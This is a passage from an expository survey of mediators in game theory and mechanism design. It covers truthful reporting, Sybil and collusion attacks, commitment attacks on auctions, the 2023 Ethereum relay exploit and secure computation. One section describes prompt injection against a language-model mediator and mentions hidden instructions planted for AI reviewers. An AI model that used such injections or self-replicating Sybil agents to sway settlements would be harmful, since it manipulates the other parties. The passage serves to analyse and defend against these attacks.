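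The principle doesn't guarantee that a mediator can get honest reports for every outcome it wants. Every low-cost firm in the example would claim a cost of 15, so the reports would all be the same and reveal nothing. Each firm would then set its price knowing only its own cost, with low-cost firms charging 17.25 and high-cost firms 24.75. The honest equivalent is a service that recommends 17.25 to any firm reporting 0 and 24.75 to any firm reporting 15, whatever the other firm reports. Firms have no reason to lie to this service, but its recommendations tell them nothing about each other's costs.

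When honesty is an equilibrium, it is guaranteed to be best for an agent only if that agent expects the others to be honest, and the mediator's rule may also have dishonest equilibria. The revelation principle also takes the list of agents as given, so it offers no protection against an agent who joins twice.

### Paying for honesty with information

In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) determine how much a mediator can achieve when it has to give agents a reason to be honest. They study a family of games, including the pricing example, in which payoffs are quadratic and each agent wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. The agents' private types are independent, and the mediator has no information of its own.

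An agent's report affects its payoff in two ways. It changes what the others do on average, and it changes how much the agent learns about their actions from its own recommendation. Let *Ā*(θ̂) be the average total action of the others when the agent reports type θ̂, and let *V*(θ, *A*) be the payoff of an agent of true type θ who expects the others' actions to total *A* and responds as well as possible. Let σ²(θ̂) be the variance of the recommendations that follow the report, which measures how much they reveal. Truthful reporting then requires, for every true type θ and every false report θ̂,

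$$\tfrac12\sigma^2(\theta) - \tfrac12\sigma^2(\hat\theta) \;\ge\; V(\theta, \bar A(\hat\theta)) - V(\theta, \bar A(\theta)).$$

The left side is the value of the information the agent gives up by lying, and the right side is what it gains by influencing the others. In the pricing example, the recommendations have a variance of 1 after either report, so a liar gives up no information. The right side is 8.6, which equals the profit from the double deviation. With many agents, joint differential privacy can make the right side negligible, but not for two firms that need to react to each other.

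When firms' private information is their costs, a mediator can't get honest reports by rewarding them with better information. High-cost firms set high prices, and a rival will follow a recommendation to charge more if it expects a high price from the other firm, so high reported costs have to go with high rival prices. But low-cost firms gain the most from a rival's high price, because they earn more on each extra customer, so they would report high costs too. Dai and Merotto prove that no informative mediation is possible in this case, whatever the distribution of costs.

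When firms have private information about demand instead, the firms that want to charge more are also the ones that benefit most from a rival's high price. Informative mediation is then possible if the weakest firm's demand is far enough below the average. With the price sensitivities of the example and no production costs, their formula requires the weakest firm's demand to be less than a fifth of the average. (Demand here means the units a firm would sell if both firms charged nothing.)

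The mediator can then ask each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If both say "below", it sometimes tells them so, and otherwise it says nothing informative. A firm that reports low demand learns more about its rival but faces lower rival prices on average, and firms whose demand is actually low find this trade-off worthwhile. Firms could not copy the scheme by talking in public, because each would hear the other's announcement whatever it had said itself. Dai and Merotto show that public talk conveys no information under the same conditions.

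Every type of firm gains when mediation is informative. But whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, even the best scheme that gets them to report honestly achieves less than a mediator that already knew their types. Firms can avoid this loss by giving the mediator direct access to their records before they know what the records will contain. Dai and Merotto mention RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Regulators have reason to treat such access differently from voluntary reports, because it can let firms coordinate when they would otherwise have lied to each other.

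### Mediators with no information of their own

In Kydd's model of diplomacy, the mediator has its own information about whether a rival would fight. Many real mediators know only what the two sides tell them. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that such a mediator can't achieve anything the two sides couldn't achieve by talking directly.

In a version of their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, so it expects either 0.5 or 0.1 from fighting. Country 1 can demand half the territory, which country 2 will always accept, or 0.9 of it, which only a high-cost country 2 will accept. The larger demand leads to war half the time but gives country 1 an average of 0.6, so country 1 chooses it.

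A low-cost country 2 would like to prove that it is willing to fight. But if saying so made country 1 demand less, a high-cost country 2 would say it too, since it would keep 0.5 instead of 0.1. Likewise, if what country 2 told a mediator led to a smaller demand for one type, the other type would imitate it. Country 2 would have no reason to lie only if its reports never changed the demand, and then the mediator would be useless. Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for any mediation procedure and any mediator bias, as long as each side can refuse a settlement and fight.

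They also reanalysed data that an earlier researcher had used to show that mediation helps settle disputes between states. Mediators who only passed on information, and had none of their own, made no significant difference. This fits the theory, but the lack of a significant effect could also come from the difficulty of working out, decades later, what a mediator knew.

The theorem depends on what each side doesn't know about the other. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each side is unsure of the other's costs or resolve. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) assumes instead that each side is unsure of the other's strength, and therefore of its own chance of winning. A mediator who keeps secrets can then do better than simple direct talks when war is costly or the uncertainty is large.

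Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. A strong side takes 90% of the remainder from a weak opponent and half of it from another strong one, so it expects 0.72 or 0.4 of the original prize from fighting. It will accept an equal split only if it thinks its opponent has at most a 31% chance of being weak. If 40% of opponents are weak, it will refuse. In Hörner and colleagues' solution, the mediator offers the strong side 0.72 in about 79% of uneven matches and proposes an equal split in the rest. A strong side that receives an equal offer puts the chance of a weak opponent at 31% and accepts. A weak side can admit its weakness to the mediator because its opponent won't always find out.

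To stop weak sides from bluffing, the mediator also has to walk out of 69% of the meetings in which both sides claim to be strong, and walking out leads to war. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may lose its advantage if the mediator can't commit to this, and Kydd doubted that diplomats could. It might be easier to commit a program to walking out.

Mediators can also help people who don't fully understand their own position. *Shuttle Diplomacy* models economic disputes in which private meetings help each side discover its own costs and benefits from settling. Fey and Ramsay's result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each side already knows what it stands to lose.

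### Misleading one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that people often have reason to misreport even to a program that works only for them. In its model, each user enters some private information, such as a cost or a valuation, into a learning agent. The agents are no-regret learners, like those that a mediator can steer with payments, and they play a game against each other many times. The users decide only what to tell their agents, so their choice of reports is itself a game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game.

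They work through a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price is 1 minus total output. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. The agents settle on the equilibrium for the costs that the firms declare, with these results:

| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
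| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost to its agent makes the agent produce too much. The rival's agent learns to produce less in response, and the firm gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. The firm's agent could not have found this strategy on its own, because it only reacts to what its rival does and doesn't account for how the rival will adapt. But the other firm has the same incentive, and when both understate their costs as much as is individually worthwhile, each makes a profit of 1/50 instead of 1/36, while their customers benefit from the lower price.

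Manipulation has different effects in the two other kinds of game that Kolumbus and Nisan study. In dominance-solvable games, repeatedly ruling out inferior actions leaves a single outcome. In one example, a player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and gets a payoff of 2 by playing it. This player can get almost 3 by exaggerating the value of their other action to their agent, and the second player gains too. In opposing-interests games, such as variants of matching pennies, one player wants to match the other, who wants to avoid a match. Each player can gain by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie optimally, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

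Users can also gain by lying to their agents in second-price auctions, where the usual advice is to bid truthfully. In a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan had learning agents bid against each other repeatedly for the same kind of item. In a second-price auction, an agent that always loses gets nothing from any of its bids, so it never learns to bid its user's full value. When the two users' values were 1 and 0.5, the winner paid only about 0.27 on average. Against the user with a value of 0.5, a user with a true value of 0.4 therefore loses every auction by reporting it honestly, but can claim a value of 1, win every time and gain about 0.13 per auction.

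In a first-price auction, the agents' bids settle close to the second-highest value. A user who exaggerated their value to their agent would only win items for more than they are worth to that user, so users do best to report their values honestly. The proof covers a common class of learning algorithms, and only when their behaviour converges. An earlier study, in which agents first bid randomly for a long period, found that they did learn to bid their true values in second-price auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the effect to be smaller with many bidders. Still, an auction designer can't assume that a strategy-proof rule will remain strategy-proof when people bid through software agents.

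One remedy for false reports is to infer people's preferences from their choices instead of asking. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that offers larger subsidies to people who need more persuasion, for example to take the train. If the regulator relied on what people said, everyone would claim to strongly prefer driving. If it infers preferences from past trips, a pretender has to keep driving even when the train would be better, which reduces the gain from pretending. The deterrent is stronger when different types of people are hard to tell apart, because faking then works less reliably. The model assumes that a pretender imitates one fixed type, and someone who could switch between types might do better. Inferring preferences this way also gives the regulator a record of everyone's journeys.

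### One party under several names

In a false-name attack, also called a Sybil attack, one party takes part under several identities. Rules that are strategy-proof when each party has only one identity can be manipulated this way.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders can bid on any combination of items, and the auction allocates the items to maximize the total of the winning bids. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value of the other bidders' winning bids. Bidding truthfully is best as long as each bidder has only one identity.

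Suppose two neighbouring plots of land are for sale. Carla values the pair at 100 and Dan values it at 80, and a single plot is worthless to either. If both bid honestly, Carla wins and pays 80. But Dan can register two companies and have each bid 90 for one plot, so that together they outbid Carla, 180 to 100. If the first company were absent, Carla would win the pair, which she values at 100. Because it takes part, the other bidders get only 90 in reported value, so it pays the difference of 10. The second company also pays 10, and Dan gets land that he values at 80 for 20. The seller receives 60 less than if Dan had bid honestly, and the land goes to the person who values it less.

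*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) reports that earlier researchers proved no auction for combinations of items can both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. Under some mild assumptions, an auction that resists false names can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value with *m* items, which is two thirds with two items and a fifth with nine.

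Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate how much people lose to false identities in a simpler problem. A mediator divides a reward of 10 equally among all the identities that sign up, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. Someone who signs up once alongside three others makes 2.4, while signing up twice makes 3.8. If the others still sign up once, the most profitable number of identities is 14, which makes about 6.8. But if all four people reason this way, they each create 18 or 19 identities and make only about 0.6 each.

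To prevent this, the mediator has to make the reward shrink as more people join. A second identity is unprofitable only if two shares of the new, smaller reward are worth no more than one share of the old. Each share must therefore at least halve whenever someone joins. With a total reward *R*, the most generous rule that works even when identities are free pays out

$$r(n) = \frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}\,R$$

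when *n* people sign up. Two people still share the full 10, but four share only 5 and ten share about 0.2. With four people, this is better than letting everyone cheat. With ten it is much worse, since ten people who each created nine identities under the equal split would still have 1 left between them after paying for them. Better rules exist if the participants know how many real people there are, but on the open internet they usually don't.

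False identities do more damage when each can commit to acting independently, as when one owner sets up several AI agents and leaves them alone. In the two-firm market above, a firm gains nothing by just splitting its output between two names. But suppose it gives its true cost to two separate agents, and the market settles into the equilibrium for three competitors. Each agent produces 1/8, so the firm produces 1/4 in total and its rival 1/8. These outputs, and the firm's profit of 1/32, are the same as when it understated its cost to a single agent. Making users prove their costs would therefore not stop this manipulation. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that in a similar market with ten other competitors, a firm earns the most by appearing as eleven firms, which by their formula more than triples its profit.

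### Checking identities

The obvious defence against false identities is to check who people are, which is meant to make a second identity more expensive. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna treat the problem as a question of cost. Traditional mechanism design in effect assumes that a second identity is infinitely expensive, while much of the work on false names assumes that it is free.

A fee for each identity is a poor substitute for an identity check, which can make the first identity easy to get and the second nearly impossible. In the reward example, a second identity adds 1.5 to someone's income, so the fee has to be at least 1.5, or 60% of an honest participant's share. With 100 participants, it would have to be 98%. Another option is to divide the reward in proportion to the money that participants lock up. They then gain nothing by splitting their money between several names, but most of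 the reward goes to the rich.

A good identity check restores the guarantees that depend on one identity per party, and it may be good enough for a bank or a national spectrum auction. In other settings it has two weaknesses. First, people can sell or rent out their identities, and the check fails if a false name costs less than the buyer gains by using it. Second, whoever runs the check knows who is behind every name and could sell false credentials, so participants need to trust that party much as they trust the mediator.

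With AI agents, the check has to identify the owner, because two separate programs can serve the same person. Copying an agent costs little more than running it, and each copy can have its own account, history and negotiating style. Limiting each owner to one agent would be simple but would rule out legitimate uses, such as a company using agents for several departments. The mediator could instead let an owner run many agents and treat them as one participant, but this works only if owners can't hide behind other people or shell companies.

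### Coalitions

Separate parties can also collude against a mediator. The second-price auction for a single item resists lies and false names, but not collusion. If three bidders value a painting at 100, 70 and 60 and bid honestly, the price is 70. If they agree that only the first will bid, and there is no reserve price, the painting sells for nothing and they can share the 70 they saved.

Such a group, known as a bidding ring, needs its own mediator to collect valuations and divide the gains, and is exposed to the same attacks. If the ring shares the 70 equally, each member gets about 23. A member who joined under two names would get two of four shares, or 35. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that large rings are vulnerable to this if they always let the member with the highest value win and pay out all the gains. Rings can still profit if they pay the losers less. Anonymity therefore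 gives the auctioneer some protection against collusion, and strict identity checks would remove that protection.

Monderer and Tennenholtz designed the strong mediated equilibrium to deal with coalitions. It requires that when everyone delegates, no group can leave and choose actions that make all its members better off. With *c* as the mediator's plan and *N* as the set of all agents, the condition is that for every group *S* and every joint action *b<sub>S</sub>*, at least one member *i* of the group satisfies

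$$u_i(b_S, c_{N \setminus S}) \le u_i(c_N).$$

Whether a mediator can achieve this depends partly on what it sees. Suppose two farms each get 2 by sharing water through a mediator. A farm that refuses to delegate can divert water from either the north or the south channel, and gets 5 if the other farm isn't guarding that channel and nothing if it is. A mediator that sees which channel the farm has chosen can always send the other farm to guard it. A mediator that knows only that the farm didn't sign up has to guess, so the farm gets 2.5 on average by diverting water. That is more than the 2 it gets from sharing, so it will leave.

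Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, ask for more than Monderer and Tennenholtz did. They require that no group gain by leaving the mediator, whatever the agents outside the group do. A mediator that sees only who has delegated can achieve this in essentially no interesting game except the prisoner's dilemma. They therefore let the mediator see everything non-clients do, as if it sat on a router that carried everyone's messages. Even then, it fails in many common settings, including job scheduling and network design. It does better if it can also promise payments, and in a broad class of games it can then reach the fairest outcome without ever having to pay. But such a mediator is far more intrusive than one that just counts its clients, and agents who act before it does must be unable to hide their moves.

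In voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no non-dictatorial rule always makes honest voting an equilibrium. Peleg and Procaccia (2007), in *Mediators Enable Truthful Voting*, identify voting rules under which a mediator can make honest voting safe even from coalitions. But they assume that voters know one another's preferences, which real voters rarely do. A mediator whose plan depends on those preferences would have to ask for them, and voters could again report them falsely.

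The strong mediated equilibrium also leaves out side payments. It counts a group as stable if even one member would lose by leaving, but if one member would gain 3 and another would lose 1, the first can pay the second 2 and both come out ahead. A single owner with several identities doesn't need to arrange the payment, because only the total matters. Tennenholtz's result that a group of 120 can have a mediator that is proof against any five of its members therefore assumes that the members are separate parties. If one owner controlled six of them, the guarantee would not cover that owner, and the mediator would see only six separate clients who had not communicated.

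## Agents who write the rules, commit first or attack the system

An agent who tells the truth, signs up once and colludes with nobody can still use a mediator to its own advantage. It can write the mediator's rules, commit to a course of action before the mediator starts, or exploit a flaw in the software that carries out the rules.

### The power to propose

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions fixed in advance. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. The researchers tested this in one-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. With contracts, selfish agents achieved much of the cooperation they had failed to reach without them. The researchers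 also proved that if agents can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them slightly better off than they would be without one. The proposer keeps the rest, and so wants the total to be as large as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 is enough for both to cooperate and split the gain equally. If the proposer adds a clause requiring the responder to pay the proposer 0.9 when both cooperate, the responder still does best to cooperate. When the proposer cooperates, the responder gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The proposer also cooperates and ends up with 2.9, taking 1.9 of the pair's total gain of 2 from cooperation.

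The experiments measured the group's total reward, so they don't show how the trained agents divided it. Letting several agents make proposals isn't enough either. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the guarantee of efficiency can fail with two proposers. A vote among rival proposals, like the one Tewolde and colleagues held in CoopEval, at least gives each proposer a reason to offer the others more.

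The responder's only protection is the right to refuse, which is worth little to an agent that can't recognise a bad contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group accepted contracts that left them worse off than no deal in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with between 0 and 0.6% for the middle and top groups. A proposer can therefore sometimes take more than the whole gain from a deal with a weak model. A simple program that calculates the profit before the model signs would prevent this, but it wouldn't get the model a fair share. Who gained at whose expense could be predicted more reliably from which companies made the models than from the models' capability.

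### Promises that backfire

Agents could try to avoid the proposer's power by each making a separate, binding promise to pay the other for cooperating, instead of signing a joint contract. Economists had long expected such promises to work, since each agent gains more from the other's cooperation than the payment needed to secure it. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) showed that these promises often fail to produce cooperation.

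In their example, two people can each contribute to a shared good, at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. A lone contributor now gets 1 and the other gets 2, so neither can do better by holding back. Both contribute and the payments cancel out.

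But row has a better promise to make. While column's offer stands, row can promise to pay column 1.1 for *every* contribution, including row's own. The game becomes:

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row's promise to pay for its own contribution makes contributing unattractive to row, whatever column does, even though the promise looks generous. Column knows this and contributes alone, for a profit of 0.1. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Column could have done the same to row, so the pair of honest promises isn't an equilibrium.

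Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test. A player's "solo payoff" is the most that player could guarantee by making promises while the other made none:

$$u_i^{s} = \sup_{t_i}\ \min_{\mu \in NE(t_i)} \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\mu, t_i)\right].$$

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the set of payments that player *i* promises, and *NE*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of equilibria of the resulting game. The formula assumes the equilibrium that is worst for *i*. With two players, an outcome can last only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. In the contribution game each player's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome reaches a total of 6.

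Some prisoner's dilemmas pass the test. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best the row player can do alone is to defect and pay the column player just over 1 to cooperate. That leaves row just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation, and promises can sustain cooperation there. Each act of cooperation in this game adds 1 to the total payoff. The contribution game differs because the first contribution adds 3 and the second only 1, which makes it lucrative to pay the other player to contribute alone.

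Promises can even wreck a good outcome that the players would have reached without them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome for the pair is for row to swerve and column to go straight, which is already an equilibrium. Row can eliminate this equilibrium by promising to pay column 20 if that outcome occurs. Row would then get −19 from swerving when column goes straight, and −10 from crashing, so row will go straight whatever column does. Column therefore swerves, and row gets 2 instead of 1. Row never has to pay, because the outcome that would trigger the payment doesn't occur.

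One repair is to hold a vote after everyone has made their promises, in which any player can cancel all the promises and return everyone to the original game. Geffner and colleagues show that the players can then reach any division of the highest possible total payoff, provided it leaves each of them better off than some equilibrium of the original game. But they consider this right to cancel unrealistic, since the promises are supposed to be binding.

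They therefore propose that players make promises in small steps. In each round, a player can add only a limited amount to what they will pay in each outcome. Everyone sees the new promises, and another round follows only if all agree. Otherwise, the players choose their actions, bound by the promises made so far.

The main example is a game in which both players choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, row gets 10 and column gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. If row can make only one offer, it will promise to pay column just over 1 if both choose B, because that is enough to make B column's best reply to B. Column would end up with about −2, which is worse than no deal. With a limit of 1 per round, row can add 1 to the promise in each of six rounds, until both choosing B gives row 4 and column 3. If row stops early, both play A and get 0. Row can't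 avoid this punishment by making one large promise, because the most it can add in a round is 1, and with a payment of 1, A is still column's best reply to A.

The limit also protects the drivers in Chicken. Row would have to promise more than 11 to make going straight row's best choice whatever column does, and column can end the process after row's first small step toward that amount.

The procedure works for every finite game except a few in which the original equilibrium is so finely balanced that even a tiny promise can upset it. But it doesn't determine which division the players will reach. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default, such as equal shares, that applies unless the players explicitly agree otherwise. Someone must choose that default, and someone must record the promises, count the votes and enforce the payments. Geffner and colleagues note that a mediator could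 do this.

### Binding oneself before the auction

A bidder can manipulate an honestly run auction by making a threat it can't withdraw. Ordinary threats to overbid are rarely believable, because carrying one out means paying too much. A smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers execute as written, makes the threat believable because the bidder can't change its mind after installing it.

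Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, define a side contract as a program that a player installs to act for them in another game. They compare attacks that use side contracts to ransomware, which releases a victim's files only for a payment. A game is "side contract resilient" if its equilibrium stays the same when every player can install such programs. They examined two published smart contracts that do much the same job, buying and selling goods, and found that only one was resilient. In the other, the seller could force a buyer who had received the goods to declare that they hadn't arrived properly and so lose a deposit. For two players who move in turn and see every move, a computer can check resilience efficiently, but in general the problem is intractable.

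Their auction attack is named after the Stackelberg game, economists' term for a game in which one player commits first. They develop it further in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023). Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical items to the two highest bidders, who pay what they bid. Three bidders value an item at 25, 50 and 75, and everyone knows this. Normally, the two stronger bidders each offer just over 25, which the weakest won't match. They make profits of about 25 and 50, and the auctioneer collects about 50.

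The weakest bidder now installs a program that will bid two cents if both rivals bind themselves to bid one cent. If either refuses, it will bid just over 50. If the rivals give in, the attacker wins one item and they draw lots for the other. Otherwise, they face an attacker willing to pay 50.

| | Normal auction | Rivals defy the threat | Rivals give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker (value 25)** | 0 | −25 | 25 |
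| **Bidder with value 50** | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| **Bidder with value 75** | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| **Auctioneer** | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The figures ignore differences of a few cents. Both rivals do better by giving in. The strongest bidder loses 12.5 compared with a normal auction, and the auctioneer loses almost everything. The attacker would lose 25 if it had to carry out the threat, but it never has to.

If the strongest bidder commits first, the attack needs hardly any threat. The strongest bidder can offer the same lottery and say that it will otherwise bid as usual. It then makes 75, the middle bidder again gets about 25, and the weakest gets 12.5 instead of nothing. All three bidders are at least as well off as before, and only the auctioneer loses. The program has the same effect as a bidding ring, but the bidders don't need to trust one another or pay anyone afterwards.

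The auction's rules don't prevent this. The attack also works in second-price auctions and in the auctions that blockchains use to decide which transactions to include next. Making an auction resistant to lies doesn't help, because no bidder is lying about a value. Landis and Schwartzbach present the attack as a theoretical weakness, not as something bidders have done.

The attack could fail if one bidder values the item far more than the others do. If the strongest bidder's value were 120, defying the threat would earn that bidder 70 and joining the lottery only 60, so the bidder would refuse. But in a larger auction, the attacker can promise such bidders an item outright and let the rest draw lots. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that when values are spread evenly and there are many bidders, the attack almost always works as long as bidders outnumber items by less than about 53%. Auctions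 with more bidders per item are safer because the lottery offers each bidder a poor chance of winning.

A minimum price limits the damage from the attack but doesn't stop it. With a minimum of 20 in the example, the strongest bidder would still prefer the lottery, by 27.5 to 25, but the auctioneer would collect 40 instead of nothing. Ethereum, the blockchain that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse in most detail, charges a base fee of this kind but destroys it, so the fee doesn't protect the income of whoever sells the space.

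Secrecy would help if it stopped bidders from proving what they had bound themselves to do, because the attacker's program has to check this before it lowers its own bid. Blockchains generally make programs public, which allows this check. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) explains why the attacker doesn't need a program that can always work out what another program will do, which a well-known theorem rules out. The attacker can demand that its rivals install one exact program, and then its own program only has to compare the text.

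Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that blockchains might replace auctions with lotteries when bidders' values are similar. A free lottery gives the attacker nothing to take, but anyone can improve their odds by entering under several names.

A player who commits early can also get around the simple mediator in the prisoner's dilemma. Row could install a program that defects unless column binds itself to cooperate directly, in which case the program cooperates with probability 55%. Column gets 1.1 on average by accepting, but would get only 1 by delegating to the mediator, which would defect because row hasn't delegated. Row averages 2.45, compared with 2 if both had delegated. Row has taken most of the gain by acting before column could sign up, even though the mediator followed its rule perfectly. If both players can install programs, the advantage goes to whoever is first, which in practice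 means whoever controls the order in which commitments take effect.

### The April 2023 relay attack

In the attacks described so far, the mediator works as announced. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million from a mediator that did not work as announced. It was an Ethereum relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks of transactions to validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks to the ledger. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost to obtain blocks through relays.

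The owners of trading bots had to trust the relay with their planned trades. A bot might spot someone about to buy a rarely traded token, buy the token first, and sell it once the other purchase had raised the price. This is profitable only if the trades go through in that order, so anyone who learns of the plan early can turn it against the bot. The relay therefore showed a validator what a block would pay but hid the contents until the validator had signed a commitment to use that block.

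The brothers ran their own validator. They placed purchases as bait, and bots responded by planning large purchases of the same tokens. When the brothers' turn came, their validator returned a signed commitment with false entries in it, and the relay released the contents of the block. The brothers then built a different block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the brothers' own tokens. The bots bought tokens that they could no longer resell for close to what they had paid.

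The relay was supposed to keep validators from seeing the trades until they were bound to carry them out. It failed because it treated a signature as a commitment without making sure that the signature bound the validator to anything. The relay's operator hadn't taken a bribe or sold anyone's secrets.

Developers fixed this by having relays publish the signed block first and release its contents to the validator only if publication succeeds. A smaller weakness remains, because a validator who has seen the contents can still sign a second, conflicting block and try to spread it faster than the first. Toon (2026) recounts in *Code is Law* that the brothers themselves pointed out a weakness of this kind soon after the attack, under the name Low Carb Crusader.

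US prosecutors charged them in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. The jury at their trial in November 2025 could not agree on a verdict. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She found that, even with the evidence read as favourably to the government as possible, they had not made the material misrepresentation that a fraud conviction requires.

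The false entries in the signed commitment were the obvious candidate for a misrepresentation, but Chowdhary (2026) reports in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that they made no difference to how the relay behaved. On that view, the relay released the trades because of the bug, not because the false entries deceived it. Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, and said she was not deciding whether it was moral or broke some other law.

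Prosecutors had also relied on the idea that an honest validator owes duties to other users. Toon reports that lawyers in the industry welcomed the rejection of this theory, which one of them had feared would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. The ruling is less welcome for people who use software as a mediator. When ITG misused its clients' orders, regulators could cite its written promises to those clients, but the brothers had made no such promise to the bots' owners. The owners had relied on the relay's code to constrain validators, and when it failed, the fraud charges gave them no further protection.

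### Persuading a language-model mediator

Unlike the relay, a mediator that is a language model can't reliably separate its instructions from the parties' submissions, because it reads both as text. A party can submit text that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Even a party that reports its preferences truthfully might sway the model with a confident tone, a long submission or an appeal to an invented authority.

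People with something to gain do try to manipulate AI systems. In 2025, journalists found research manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers to judge the work favourably. The manuscripts show that authors thought the trick worth trying, but not how often it worked. A reviewer is also not quite a mediator between two parties.

The main experiments with mediators for AI agents provide little evidence about the danger of manipulation. The mediator was ordinary software in CoopEval and in Ng and Shen's barter market, and the people in Yang and Nyarko's negotiations had little reason to manipulate the language model. A direct test would give a model the same dispute many times, vary only how one side presents the facts, and measure how much the settlement changes.

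Until such tests show otherwise, it seems safer to let the model propose a settlement than impose one. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller's text leads the model to recommend 110, the buyer can refuse, or a checking program can refuse for the buyer. The right to refuse is much less useful against a smaller shift. If the model would have recommended 80 and the seller's text moves it to 95, the buyer still gains from the deal and will probably accept. The buyer never sees the 80, and an unmanipulated model could also have recommended 95.

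## Replacing the mediator with exchanges among the parties

Relying on a separate mediator creates the risk that someone will leak a secret, rig a random draw or attack the relay. The parties could avoid these risks by talking to one another and doing the mediator's work themselves. Game theorists call such conversation "cheap talk" because it doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds no one, and they have studied what it can achieve since the 1980s. Cryptographers began working on nearly the same problem in 1982.

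### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets parties jointly compute a function of their secrets and learn only the result. Suppose three firms have lost 12, 30 and 25 million dollars to the same fraud. They want to know the total without revealing their own losses to each other. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each firm splits its loss into three shares by picking two numbers from 0 to 99 at random and choosing the third so that the three add up to its loss. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

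| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's loss** | 47 | 81 | 84 | 12 |
| **B's loss** | 65 | 9 | 56 | 30 |
| **C's loss** | 18 | 73 | 34 | 25 |
| **Sum (last two digits)** | 30 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three results are 30, 63 and 74. They add up to 167, and the last two digits give the total loss of 67. Firm A has received one share from each of the others, but a single share is just a random number. A can subtract its own loss from the total and learn that B and C lost 55 between them, but it could have worked that out from an honest mediator's answer too.

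Multiplying shared numbers takes more messages than adding them. A computer can break any calculation into additions and multiplications, so the parties can keep every intermediate value split into shares and reveal only the final result. They could work out the winner of an auction this way, or a private recommendation for each player in a game.

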